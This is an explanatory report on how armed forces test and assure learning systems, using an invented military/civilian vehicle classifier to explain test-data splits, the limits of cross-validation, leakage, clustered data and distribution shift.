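# Testing and assuring military learning systems under changing conditions and attack

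## Learning systems, their tests, and the step from test score to field

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour its developers have wholly or partly fitted to data. Armed forces use such systems to recognise objects in imagery, steer uncrewed vehicles, run electronic warfare equipment and advise commanders. Before fielding one, they must decide, largely from test results, whether to trust it. The methods for doing so come from statistics, software and safety engineering, and the older practice of testing weapons. Defence ministries have also begun to write rules for making this decision, such as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

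The central difficulty is that a test happens before use, on existing data and the current version of the system. Afterwards, the conditions change, an opponent starts to interfere, and the developers may update the system.

### How a system learns from examples

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers instead set up a process in which a model acquires a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model does well on the examples, as judged by a numerical measure of success called an objective function. Developers choose this measure,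 and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters only to improve it.

A tester can inspect the code of a conventional program and reason about what it will do. This is mostly not possible with a large trained model. A model that interprets images, for example, may have hundreds of millions of parameters, few of which mean anything to a human reader. Testers therefore have to run the model and observe what it does.

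In supervised learning, each training example carries a label with the right answer, and the model learns to predict labels for new examples. Other models are trained to find patterns in unlabelled data, or learn by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Supervised learning is the easiest to score because every test item has a known answer. Military test procedures are also most developed for supervised learning. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, concentrates on it and leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

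### An invented vehicle classifier

The following case and all its numbers are invented. An aircraft carries a camera and a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories. The classifier labels each vehicle in the camera's images as military or civilian. Its developers have 10,000 labelled images, 200 from each of 50 flights. Of these flights, 45 were over desert and 5 over snow, giving 9,000 desert images and 1,000 snow images. The air force that ordered the classifier wants to know how often it will be wrong on the missions its crews will fly.

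### Training, validation and test data

Scoring the classifier on the images it learned from would prove little. A model with enough parameters can fit accidental features of its examples, such as a shadow beside most of the trucks, and then do badly on new images. This is called overfitting, and developers guard against it by dividing their data.

Developers use the training data to adjust the model's parameters. They use the validation data to compare versions of the model and choose its hyperparameters, the settings that control the learning, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They keep the test data out of this process until they have finished. The US Department of Defense guidebook gives 10 to 30 per cent as a typical share to set aside for testing, or between 1,000 and 3,000 of the classifier's images.

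Suppose the developers set aside 2,000 images for testing. They can use the other 8,000 for both training and validation through k-fold cross-validation. With k equal to five, they split the 8,000 images into five groups of 1,600, train on four groups, score the result on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served once as the validation data. When the scores stop improving, they fix the settings, train a final model on all 8,000 images, and score it on the 2,000 they set aside.

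The last step matters because the validation score overstates how well the model will do on new data. The developers picked this version because it did better than the others on the validation data, and some of that success will have been luck. If they adjust the model after seeing its test score and then test it again, the test score becomes inflated too, because after a few rounds the test set is serving as a second validation set.

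For this reason, the US Department of Defense manual adds a fourth set, the independent test data. Developers and testers share the ordinary test data, which may come from the same population as the training data. The independent set shares no items with the other three, and testers do not show it to developers. This set must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike anything in the training data.

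### Frozen, retrained at intervals, or learning in service

How well a test result holds up later depends on whether the system changes after the test. A frozen system stops learning before it enters service, so its parameters in the field are, at least in principle, the ones that were tested. A system that its developers retrain at intervals goes through a series of frozen versions, each fitted to newer data. A system that learns in service adjusts its own parameters as it operates, so after a month of flying, no one has tested the exact model on board. A 2025 article in the magazine Defense Acquisition makes the same distinction between "Learned AI" and "Learning AI", which keeps changing in the operational environment.

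Learning systems are much easier to assure if they are frozen, meaning that their models stay fixed after training. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, recommends such models for early uses of machine learning in air systems in its guidance *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). It expects significant certification problems for safety functions that adapt in operation.

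*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), treats it as certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data. It concludes that developers must keep monitoring, retraining and re-evaluating the model for as long as it is in use. A frozen classifier with 1,000 snow images in its training data will be no better over snow next winter. Retraining might improve it, but would produce a different classifier from the one that passed the test. Freezing the model keeps the tested version in use, but gives up any improvement that retraining might bring.

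### Testing, evaluation and assurance

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field. Testing produces data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. Whoever decides whether to field the system, normally an authority outside the test organisation, weighs that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. A commander may reasonably field a mediocre system in an emergency, and no one is obliged to field a system because it tested well.

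The military also divides testing into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification and helps engineers improve it. Operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. According to the National Academies committee, a US Air Force aircraft traditionally passes through the two in sequence and is then ready to field, and testing and development end when it reaches full operational capability. The committee judges that this arrangement worked well for some seventy years but fails for AI, which has no comparable end point.

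In engineering, verification means checking that a system was built to its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. The classifier could pass verification by meeting a specification written for desert and still fail validation for a force going to the Arctic. The US Department of Defense's guidebook defines both words more narrowly, for simulations and for data. Verifying a data set means establishing that its quality is good enough to train a credible model, and validating it means establishing that it suits the mission and environment. Neither sense of validation has much to do with "validation data", which are the images that developers use for tuning.

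*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of them from the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. This confidence applies only when the system is operating within its defined scope, and it must last throughout the system's life, which a single test before fielding can hardly ensure on its own.

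Engineers set out the grounds for trusting a system in an assurance case, which the UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* also calls a safety case. It has three parts: a claim about what must be true of the system, observations that serve as evidence for or against the claim, and an argument for why evidence gathered in one setting supports a claim about another.

For the classifier, the claim might be that in daylight, over desert and snow, it labels at most one in a hundred civilian vehicles as military. The terrain and daylight conditions are the operating envelope, within which the claim must hold. The evidence would be the number of civilian vehicles in the test images and how many of them the classifier labelled military. Overall accuracy would be poor evidence because it combines these errors with military vehicles labelled civilian, which have very different consequences.

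The argument, which links the claims to the evidence, is the component that people most easily leave out. When the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched its Agent Network of AI agents for battle management in June 2026, it promised evidence in the form of rigorous testing and operational evaluation. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases that have both claims and evidence but in which nobody has examined the link between them, so that the paperwork gives an appearance of assurance. Their findings concern agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps with tools and memory, and they set classical machine learning aside. But the case for an image classifier has the same structure and the same danger.

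### From "it scored well" to "it will work"

Every decision to field a learning system on the strength of its tests relies on the inference that a system that scored well in the test will work in use. People make the same inference about aircraft and artillery, but there they can use physics to support it. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly with height and speed, so engineers can test at a few points and interpolate between them, and they know in advance to expect problems near the speed of sound. The US Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that, for most learned models, no theory predicts where such problems will occur. Small changes in input can produce large changes in output, and pockets of bad performance may turn up anywhere in the range of conditions. Without a theory to predict performance between test points, testers have to rely on statistical methods, which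 depend on assumptions of their own.

A little notation shows where they enter. Let *f* be the classifier that went through the test and *g* the classifier in the field. Let *T* be the population of situations behind the test images, and *U* the population that crews meet in use. Write R(*f*, *T*) for the share of errors that *f* would make in the long run on images from *T*. The tester knows only ê, the share of the test images that *f* got wrong. The commander needs R(*g*, *U*). The gap between them splits exactly into three parts:

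R(*g*, *U*) − ê = [R(*f*, *T*) − ê] + [R(*f*, *U*) − R(*f*, *T*)] + [R(*g*, *U*) − R(*f*, *U*)]

The first bracket is sampling error, which arises because a finite set of images may be easier or harder than the population it came from. The second is the effect of differences between test and field conditions. The third is the effect of changes to the system since the test. Each can be positive or negative, so a system may do better in the field than in the test, but nobody can tell from ê alone whether it will. An opponent creates a deeper problem, because once someone chooses inputs that *f* gets wrong for that very reason, *U* is no longer a fixed population with a fixed error rate. It then depends on *f* and on how hard the opponent tries.

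To treat ê as a forecast of performance in the field, then, is to accept five premises:

1. The test items are independent draws, so that each one adds fresh information.
2. They come from the population that the system will meet in use.
3. No opponent chooses the inputs or tampers with the training data.
4. The fielded system is the one that went through the test.
5. There were enough trials to support the claim.

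In peacetime commerce several of these may be roughly true at once. War puts pressure on all of them.

Military data are scarce and arrive in clumps, which makes test samples less independent. Kapusta and colleagues observe that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect. A force that can afford only 50 flights will take as many pictures as it can on each. Two hundred images from one flight share the same light, the same height and perhaps the same few trucks, so they carry much less information than 200 images from 200 flights.

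Test conditions no longer match conditions of use when forces move to a new theatre. Ninety per cent of the classifier's images show desert, but the next campaign may take place in forest or in a city. Testers also cannot easily measure how good the match is. According to the US Department of Defense's guidebook, metrics for comparing a data set with the expected operating environment are generally lacking, so experts will probably have to judge the match until later tests supply results.

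Weapons are used against opponents, so it is unreasonable to assume there will be none. Opponents used camouflage and deception long before computers, and learned models give them new ways to attack. They can use an adversarial input, which is chosen or altered to make the system err, such as a pattern on a vehicle's roof that would not confuse a human observer. An opponent with access to the training data can also poison them, so that the classifier learns something false before anyone tests it.

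Frequent updates, which a fast-moving war encourages, make the fielded system increasingly different from the tested one. Even a supposedly frozen model can change before it reaches the aircraft, because engineers may compress or convert it to run on the onboard hardware. The US Department of Defense, in its manual, tells testers to consider the effects of such changes. Retraining on the same images can also produce a different model, because training involves chance.

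The number of trials needed depends on the claim. A few hundred images may be enough to show that a classifier is right more often than not. Showing that it almost never mistakes an ambulance for an armoured carrier takes far more images, including many of ambulances in the conditions named in the claim. For snow, the classifier has data from only five flights.

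## What cross-validation estimates

The developers of the hypothetical vehicle classifier cross-validated on 8,000 images and kept 2,000 for a final test. An air force that can pay for only 50 flights may prefer to train on all 10,000 images and accept the cross-validation score as the evidence. The observed error rate ê then describes the models trained during cross-validation, rather than the final model that will be deployed.

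### The procedure step by step

Let *n* be the number of labelled images and *A* the learning procedure, meaning the whole recipe that turns a set of labelled images into a fitted model. Cross-validation with *k* folds then goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the images and deal them into *k* folds of equal size.
2. Set fold 1 aside, run *A* on the other folds, and call the resulting model *f*₁.
3. Run *f*₁ on the images in fold 1. Score each image 1 if the model labels it wrongly and 0 if it labels it correctly.
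4. Do the same for every other fold, so that each image gets one score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Average the *n* scores.
6. Run *A* on all *n* images to get *f*, the model for service.

The formula for the score is:

CV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ = *L*(*f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) for each image *i* in fold *j*

Here *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ its correct label and *f*ⱼ the model trained without fold *j*. *L* is the loss, in this case the score of 1 or 0. For a model that predicts a number, such as the distance to a vehicle, *L* might be the squared error.

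With five folds, the developers train five models on 8,000 images each and then a sixth on all 10,000. The aircraft carries the sixth, which nobody has tested on images outside its training set. The score comes from the first five, which had less training data, so it usually slightly understates how well the procedure performs with all 10,000 images. Using more folds reduces this bias but takes more training runs.

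### One fitted model, or the average of many

People read the cross-validation score as an estimate of two different error rates. One is R(*f*, *T*), the long-run error rate of the model in service on the population behind the data. The other is the average error rate of the models that the learning procedure *A* would produce from many datasets of the same size, collected in the same way. To find that average, the air force would have to repeat its 50 flights many times, collect 10,000 new images each time, run *A* on each collection, and average the error rates of the resulting models. A researcher choosing between two training methods would rather know this average, but crews need to know the error rate of the single model they fly with.

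*Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argues that standard k-fold cross-validation has no clear statistical interpretation because it mixes the fitted model's own error with the average error across training sets. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) finds that the score is a better estimate of the average than of the fitted model's own error.

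They proved this for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula to data. It finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared residuals, which are the gaps between predicted and observed values. The true error of the fitted formula depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals. If the noise is normal and has constant spread, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent for any given set of inputs. The score therefore gives no information about whether a particular fit is better or worse than such fits usually are. Two teams with the same inputs but different noise could swap scores, and each would still have as good an estimate of its own model's error as before.

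How much this matters depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data. If the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow, the difference between the two error rates becomes negligible beside the sampling error. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, the difference remains, and the correlation between the score and the model's own error falls to zero. The proof does not cover neural networks, or even linear models with regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters small. In simulations of logistic regression and regularised fits, Bates and colleagues found a weak link between the score and the fitted model's error. For classifiers, *Estimating misclassification error* recommends k-fold cross-validation for estimating the average error, and warns that using it to estimate the error of one trained model "is problematic and should not be attempted".

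Developers can estimate the error of the particular model they field by testing that same model on images held back from training. This estimate is less precise than one from cross-validation. When Bates and colleagues held back a fifth of the data in their simulations, the intervals were mostly a little over twice as wide as those from cross-validation. Developers may also be tempted to add the 2,000 test images to the training data afterwards and refit, in which case the score describes the earlier model and not the one they field. Bates and colleagues judged the effect of refitting on the intervals too small to be a major worry in practice.

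### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

The usual way to give the estimate a margin of error is to divide the standard deviation of the *n* scores by √*n* to get a standard error, then build a confidence interval around the average. A 90 per cent interval should miss the true value in one case out of ten. This calculation treats the scores as independent, which they are not, because every image is used for both training and testing.

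Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out how the dependence enters. With *m* images in each fold, the variance of the score is:

Var(CV) = [σ² + (*m* − 1)ω + (*n* − *m*)γ] / *n*

Here σ² is the variance of a single image's score, ω is the covariance of two scores in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two scores in different folds. Scores in the same fold come from the same model, so they tend to rise and fall together. Scores in different folds come from models with overlapping training data. With five folds of 2,000 images, any two training sets of 8,000 have 6,000 images in common. The usual standard error includes σ² but omits ω and γ, which are typically positive.

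Confidence intervals from cross-validation can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features each, only four of which were related to the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error in 10 per cent of cases missed it in 31 per cent. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

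Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based on the scores, including one that substitutes estimates of ω and γ, can estimate the variance without bias for every possible population. They showed that an unbiased formula would have to consist of products of pairs of scores. On average, such a formula yields *a*(σ² + μ²) + *b*(ω + μ²) + *c*(γ + μ²), where μ is the unknown true mean of the scores and the developers can choose *a*, *b* and *c*. To match the variance, *a*, *b* and *c* must equal 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*, which add up to one, but to remove μ² they must add up to zero. Reshuffling the same images and repeating the procedure does not help, because the new runs are not independent of the old ones.

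The theorem does not rule out estimators that rest on further assumptions or change the procedure. Bates and colleagues changed the procedure by setting one fold aside, cross-validating on the rest, and comparing the resulting estimate with a fitted model's errors on that fold. They repeat this over many random splits to estimate how far off cross-validation tends to be. In a further run of the simulation with 90 observations, intervals based on this method missed the true error in 13 per cent of cases, against 28 per cent for the usual intervals, and were about one and a half times as wide. But the method needs about 1,000 times as many model fits, which is difficult when a single fit of a large neural network takes days. Statisticians are still proposing alternatives, as in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025).

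### Tuning and nested cross-validation

So far *A* has been fixed. In practice developers also use cross-validation to choose settings, which makes the winning score too optimistic.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on data that contained nothing to learn. Each data set had 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, and 6,000 random features with the same distribution in both classes, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on average. After tuning by cross-validation, one type of classifier had an estimated error below 30 per cent in 18.5 per cent of the data sets, and another type in 38 per cent, although both performed at chance on fresh data.

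Their remedy is nested cross-validation, which treats the tuning as part of *A*. An outer loop sets aside each fold in turn. On the remaining folds, an inner loop runs a complete cross-validation for each candidate setting, picks the best setting and refits the model. The outer loop then scores this model on the fold set aside, which played no part in choosing it. With five folds in each loop and 20 candidate settings, the developers train 505 models. The estimates were almost unbiased in Varma and Simon's simulations. Bates and colleagues also call their method for widening intervals nested cross-validation, but it solves a different problem, and a developer who tunes a model and wants an accurate interval has to address both problems. The basic idea is older than either paper, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to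 the statistician Stone.

### Leakage and the wear on a test set

Tuning outside the loop is one form of leakage. A model benefits from leakage when its training data contain information about the test items that it will not have about new cases in use. Developers can cause leakage by accident, for instance by rescaling all the images with an average that includes the test images, or by leaving a clue to the answer in the data. Keevers cites a classifier that separated articles about atheism from articles about Christianity partly by the word "Posting", which happened to be common in the headers of the articles about Christianity.

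In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered reviews that had found leakage in 17 research fields, affecting 329 papers in all. Two of these reviews, one of 17 satellite imaging papers and the other of 30 computer security papers, found pitfalls in every paper. Because Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for reviews that reported errors, their count does not show how common leakage is in general. They also re-examined studies of civil war prediction that claimed complex models had beaten logistic regression, a far simpler method. All of these claims failed because of leakage, and the complex models did not perform substantively better. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. A defence ministry that has only a contractor's report of a test score is in the same position, and would need the data and code to check the score.

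A clean test set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose they try 20 versions of the classifier on the same 2,000 images, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 93.3 per cent. If the images were independent, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 0.56 points. If the versions' sampling errors were also independent of each other, the best of the 20 would score about one point too high on average. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but it grows as developers test more versions. The same problem arises when researchers share a benchmark, because they tend to publish only the methods that beat earlier scores. Keevers describes such test sets as going stale.

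The US Department of Defense requires a hidden test set, which slows this wear. But if testers report a score after every attempt, developers can still wear out the test set by tuning to the scores, even without seeing an image.

### Splitting by flight instead of by image

Shuffling the images in step 1 causes another problem for the classifier because it puts images from the same flight in both the training and test sets. With five folds, if a test image comes from a flight of 200 images, on average about 159 of the other 199 are in the training set. Some will show the same truck from nearly the same angle a second earlier. A model can then label the test image correctly because it was trained on a nearly identical one.

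Developers can avoid this with a grouped split, which keeps all images from one flight in the same fold. With 50 flights and five folds, each model is trained on 40 flights and tested on the other ten. If random splitting gives an accuracy of 98 per cent and grouped splitting gives 93.3 per cent, errors rise from 200 to 670 per 10,000 images, although the learning procedure and the images are the same.

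Both figures may be correct, because they estimate different things. Keevers explains this with students and schools. Leaving out one student at a time shows how well a model predicts the marks of new students at schools it already knows, while leaving out whole schools shows how well it predicts marks at new schools. Similarly, the 98 per cent figure estimates performance on further images from the 50 flights already flown. That would be useful if analysts labelled part of each flight by hand and used the model to label the rest, but crews on a new mission need the other figure, which estimates performance on new flights.

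The grouping also affects the margin of error. If the classifier mislabels one image from a flight, it is more likely to mislabel others, because they show the same vehicles in the same light. If the correlation ρ between the scores of two images from one flight is 0.3, an error on one raises the chance of an error on the other from 6.7 to about 35 per cent.

The variance formula above gives the consequence, if its blocks are now flights of *m* = 200 images. Assume that different flights are independent, so that γ is zero, and replace ω with ρσ². The variance becomes:

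(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets is called the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. Here it is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the 10,000 images give about as much information on the error rate as 10,000/60.7, or 165, independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.25 to 1.9 points, and a 95 per cent interval around 93.3 widens from about 92.8–93.8 to about 89.5–97.1. Even the wider interval is somewhat too narrow, because the models for different folds share much of their training data.

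For the five snow flights the same calculation leaves the equivalent of about 16 independent images.

Collecting more images on the same flights would hardly help, as the following plans show. They all assume 93.3 per cent accuracy and a within-flight correlation of 0.3.

| Flights | Images per flight | Total images | Design effect | Equivalent independent images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
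| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.7 | 135 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 60.7 | 165 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 300.7 | 166 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 15.7 | 637 | 1.0 |

Ten images from each of the 50 flights measure the error rate almost as well as a thousand from each. The extra images may still be useful for training. A tester who wants a narrower interval needs more flights.

The 0.3 is an assumption, but testers can estimate the real correlation from how much the error rate varies between flights. A correlation of 0.3 implies a standard deviation of nearly 14 points around the average of 6.7 per cent. Since an error rate can't fall below zero, most flights must have almost no errors and a few must have many. A commander would want to know which ones, so testers should report each flight's error rate alongside the average.

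### Keevers's wider argument

Clustered data are only one of the reasons Keevers rejects cross-validation as a sufficient test. Keevers argues more generally that cross-validation checks whether a model is consistent with the data, but cannot check whether the data are right for the purpose. It also cannot detect when its assumption of independent, identically distributed samples fails. Keevers sorts the failures into five groups.

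Cross-validation scores can be misleading when the data are poor. If the analysts who labelled the images mistook decoys for real vehicles, a model that repeats their mistake will get a high score. Data may also be missing systematically. Keevers gives the example of a model that predicts income and is trained and tested only on records of men. It may do well in every fold but badly on women.

The second group concerns sampling. It includes clustering, as with the flights, and populations that change over time, as when Google Flu Trends began to mispredict flu outbreaks after years of predicting them accurately. It also includes measurements that disturb what they measure. For example, a trading strategy may look profitable on past share prices, but buying the shares would have moved the price.

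The third category is weaknesses of the model itself. Keevers cites a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout but failed when someone moved the paddle slightly. In another example from the report, all the fertilised crops stand in sunny plots and all the unfertilised ones in dark plots. One model may rely on sunlight and another on fertiliser, and both will predict the held-out plots equally well.

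Fourth, analysts make choices that affect the score. They may drop blurred images after looking at the results, or pick a measure that does not suit the task. For example, a fraud detector that labels every transaction legitimate is highly accurate because fraud is rare, but it catches no fraud.

The last group covers requirements other than accuracy on data of the same kind: resistance to inputs an opponent has manipulated, an understandable basis for decisions, and knowledge of cause and effect.

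Keevers makes six recommendations. Developers should validate the source of the data and understand the context in which the data were collected and the model will be used. They should design experiments to improve the data, restrict the model to well-understood situations for which it has been validated, and monitor it after deployment. They should also bring in reviewers from outside the usual circle of experts to challenge assumptions and performance measures, and they should use checklists and plan the analysis in advance.

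The report surveys existing findings and includes no new experiments, and Keevers notes that its list of problems is neither systematic nor complete. Many of the objections apply equally to a single held-out test set. Wrong labels, for example, make either kind of score unreliable. Keevers acknowledges that much of the argument also applies to other statistical checks, such as p-values and confidence intervals. The report is therefore a stronger argument against accepting any single score from existing data than against cross-validation in particular.

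Keevers repeats a story, labelled as folklore, about an early neural network that seemed to tell American from German tanks but had only learned to tell day from night. This story should not count as evidence. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which disagree about whose tanks they were and whether the network had picked up the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. It concludes that the event probably never happened, and that the story probably grew out of a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The atheism and Christianity classifier illustrates a similar point and has a source.

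The error in the story is nonetheless possible, and it shows a limit of grouped splits. If every picture of one side's tanks comes from one day and every picture of the other's from one night, holding out either group leaves the model with no training examples of that class. No split of such data can separate the effect of the tanks from that of the lighting. That requires photographs of both sides' tanks by day and by night.

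### What a well-chosen split can repair

Keevers considers cross-validation a powerful tool where the problem is well structured and everyone agrees on how to measure success, as in chess or go. It makes few assumptions and is simple to do. It also uses every item for both training and testing, which helps a force that has data from only a few flights. Bates and colleagues note that other statisticians have found comparing two models to be in some sense easier than estimating the error of one. A development team may therefore be able to use cross-validation to choose between two designs even when it cannot rely on the error estimate for either.

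Developers can also avoid much of the damage described above. A grouped split removes the advantage a model gets from having seen the same flight in training. Nested loops remove the optimism from tuning, but only if the inner loop is also split by flight. Otherwise it will favour settings that help the model memorise flights. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that on pure noise, nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave results at chance level, even with small samples. Only methods that pooled training and test data produced inflated scores.

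The developers must match the groups to the claim. If the claim concerns new flights over the same ranges, they should hold out flights. If the classifier must work at new locations, and the 50 flights covered only three training areas, they should hold out whole areas, which leaves three groups to test on. If the same dozen trucks appear on many flights, holding out flights still lets the model recognise individual trucks, so the developers must ensure that no truck appears in both the training and the test data. Neighbouring satellite images resemble each other, so they need similar care. For forecasts, the developers should train on earlier data and test on later data.

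Each of these choices requires information that the score does not contain. Keevers quotes the statisticians Wang and Gelman, who found no clear general way to divide data with several levels of structure. To divide the classifier's images, the developers need a record of the flight, place, date, camera and vehicle for each one. A contractor who bought the images from several suppliers may not have those records, and without them could not reliably tell which images belong together.

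## Distribution shift: when the field differs from the test data

With a grouped split, an air force can estimate how well its classifier would do on new flights like the 50 it has already flown, but the next campaign may be quite unlike them. A distribution shift is a difference between *T*, the population the test data were drawn from, and *U*, the population in use. Its effect on the error rate is R(*f*, *U*) − R(*f*, *T*). Flying more missions over the same ranges makes the estimate of R(*f*, *T*) more precise but does not change the gap between the two error rates.

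### Three kinds of shift

With *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label, as before, a population is a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of the two. Write *p* for probabilities in the test population and *q* for probabilities in the field. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*)

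Here *p*(*x*) describes which images turn up, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each class for a given image. *p*(*y*) is the share of images in each class, and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes what images in a given class look like.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone:

*q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), but *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*)

When an air force moves from a desert to a snowy region, its image classifier undergoes covariate shift. White backgrounds become more common, but the correct label for any given picture of a truck stays the same.

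Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, while the members of each class look the same as before:

*q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), but *q*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *y*)

Suppose that half the vehicles in the test images are military and that the classifier labels 93 per cent of each class correctly, so 93 per cent of its military labels are right. It is then used over a city where only 200 of 10,000 vehicles are military. Its overall accuracy is still 93 per cent, but it labels 186 military vehicles and 686 civilian vehicles as military, so only 21 per cent of its military labels are right.

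It can also happen that the same input calls for a different answer:

*q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*)

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. Engineers call it concept drift when it develops over time. The classifier faces such a shift if a militia starts to carry fighters in the same white pickup trucks that farmers drive, even if the images do not change. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the inputs keep the same distribution while random errors corrupt the labels.

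A real campaign usually involves all three kinds of shift. A move north, for example, may bring snow, a different share of military vehicles and an enemy who uses civilian trucks.

### Reweighting the test score

If only the inputs have changed, and testers know how they have changed, they can estimate the new error rate from the old test images by giving more weight to the kinds of image that will be common in the field. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this kind of weighting in 2000, and Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues applied it to cross-validation in 2007.

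The error rate in the field is the average loss over *U*, where the sum runs over all combinations of image and answer:

R(*f*, *U*) = Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) *q*(*y* | *x*) *q*(*x*)

Under covariate shift *q*(*y* | *x*) equals *p*(*y* | *x*), so one can stand in for the other. Multiplying and dividing by *p*(*x*) then gives:

R(*f*, *U*) = Σ [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(*x*)

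This is an average over the test population, with each loss multiplied by the weight *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Testers can estimate it from their *n* scored images, where *e*ᵢ is again 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label:

Estimated R(*f*, *U*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *e*ᵢ

Suppose that the classifier's 93.3 per cent accuracy combines 97 per cent on 9,000 desert images (270 errors) with 60 per cent on 1,000 snow images (400 errors). The air force expects the next campaign to be 20 per cent desert and 80 per cent snow. The weights are then 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for each desert image and 0.8/0.1, or 8, for each snow image. The weighted errors are 60 + 3,200 = 3,260 per 10,000 images, so the change in mix alone lowers the estimated accuracy to 67.4 per cent.

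The new estimate is much less precise than the old one, because a small part of the data now carries most of the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give the same precision:

*n*ₑ = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

For the classifier this is 10,000² / (9,000 × 0.22² + 1,000 × 8²), or about 1,550 images. That is still too high, because the formula treats the images as independent, and all the snow images come from five flights. If the within-flight correlation of 0.3 also holds over snow, those 1,000 images carry about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the 60 per cent figure has a standard error of 12 points. A 95 per cent interval around 67.4 then runs from about 48 to 86, compared with 65 to 70 if the analyst treats the images as independent.

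When the terrain of the next campaign is unknown, as it often is, testers can report accuracy for each terrain and let the commander supply the mix. If a share *s* of the images show snow, accuracy is 97 − 37*s* per cent. An air force that requires 85 per cent should not rely on the classifier once snow makes up more than about a third of the images.

The mix of test items also affects comparisons between models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes two models that nearly tie on a benchmark of mostly easy questions but differ clearly on the harder ones that matter to the user. The paper examined 25 popular benchmarks in seven domains and found that their mix of items often differs from the intended one. A ministry choosing a classifier for an Arctic force could therefore buy the wrong one if most of the trial's test items came from deserts.

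Terrain is a single variable with two values. To account for light, height, camera and everything else that affects an image, testers would have to estimate the ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) for whole images. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) uses weights of this kind and leaves the error from estimating them to future research. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proposes finding the distribution closest to the original data that still matches selected statistics of unlabelled data from the new setting. In the paper's experiments, this method estimated the error under shift 30 to 70 per cent better than earlier methods, but it too needs assumptions about how the data have changed.

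### Conditions missing from the data

Reweighting fails where *p*(*x*) is zero, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Suppose that the next campaign is 50 per cent desert, 20 per cent snow and 30 per cent forest, and that the classifier's data include no forest. The desert and snow results contribute 0.5 × 97 + 0.2 × 60 = 60.5 points of accuracy. Forest could contribute anything from 0 to 30 points, so the accuracy lies between 60.5 and 90.5 per cent. Rescaling the desert and snow weights to add up to one gives 86.4 per cent, but this is correct only if the classifier does as well over forest as it does on average over the other two terrains, and the data provide no evidence of that.

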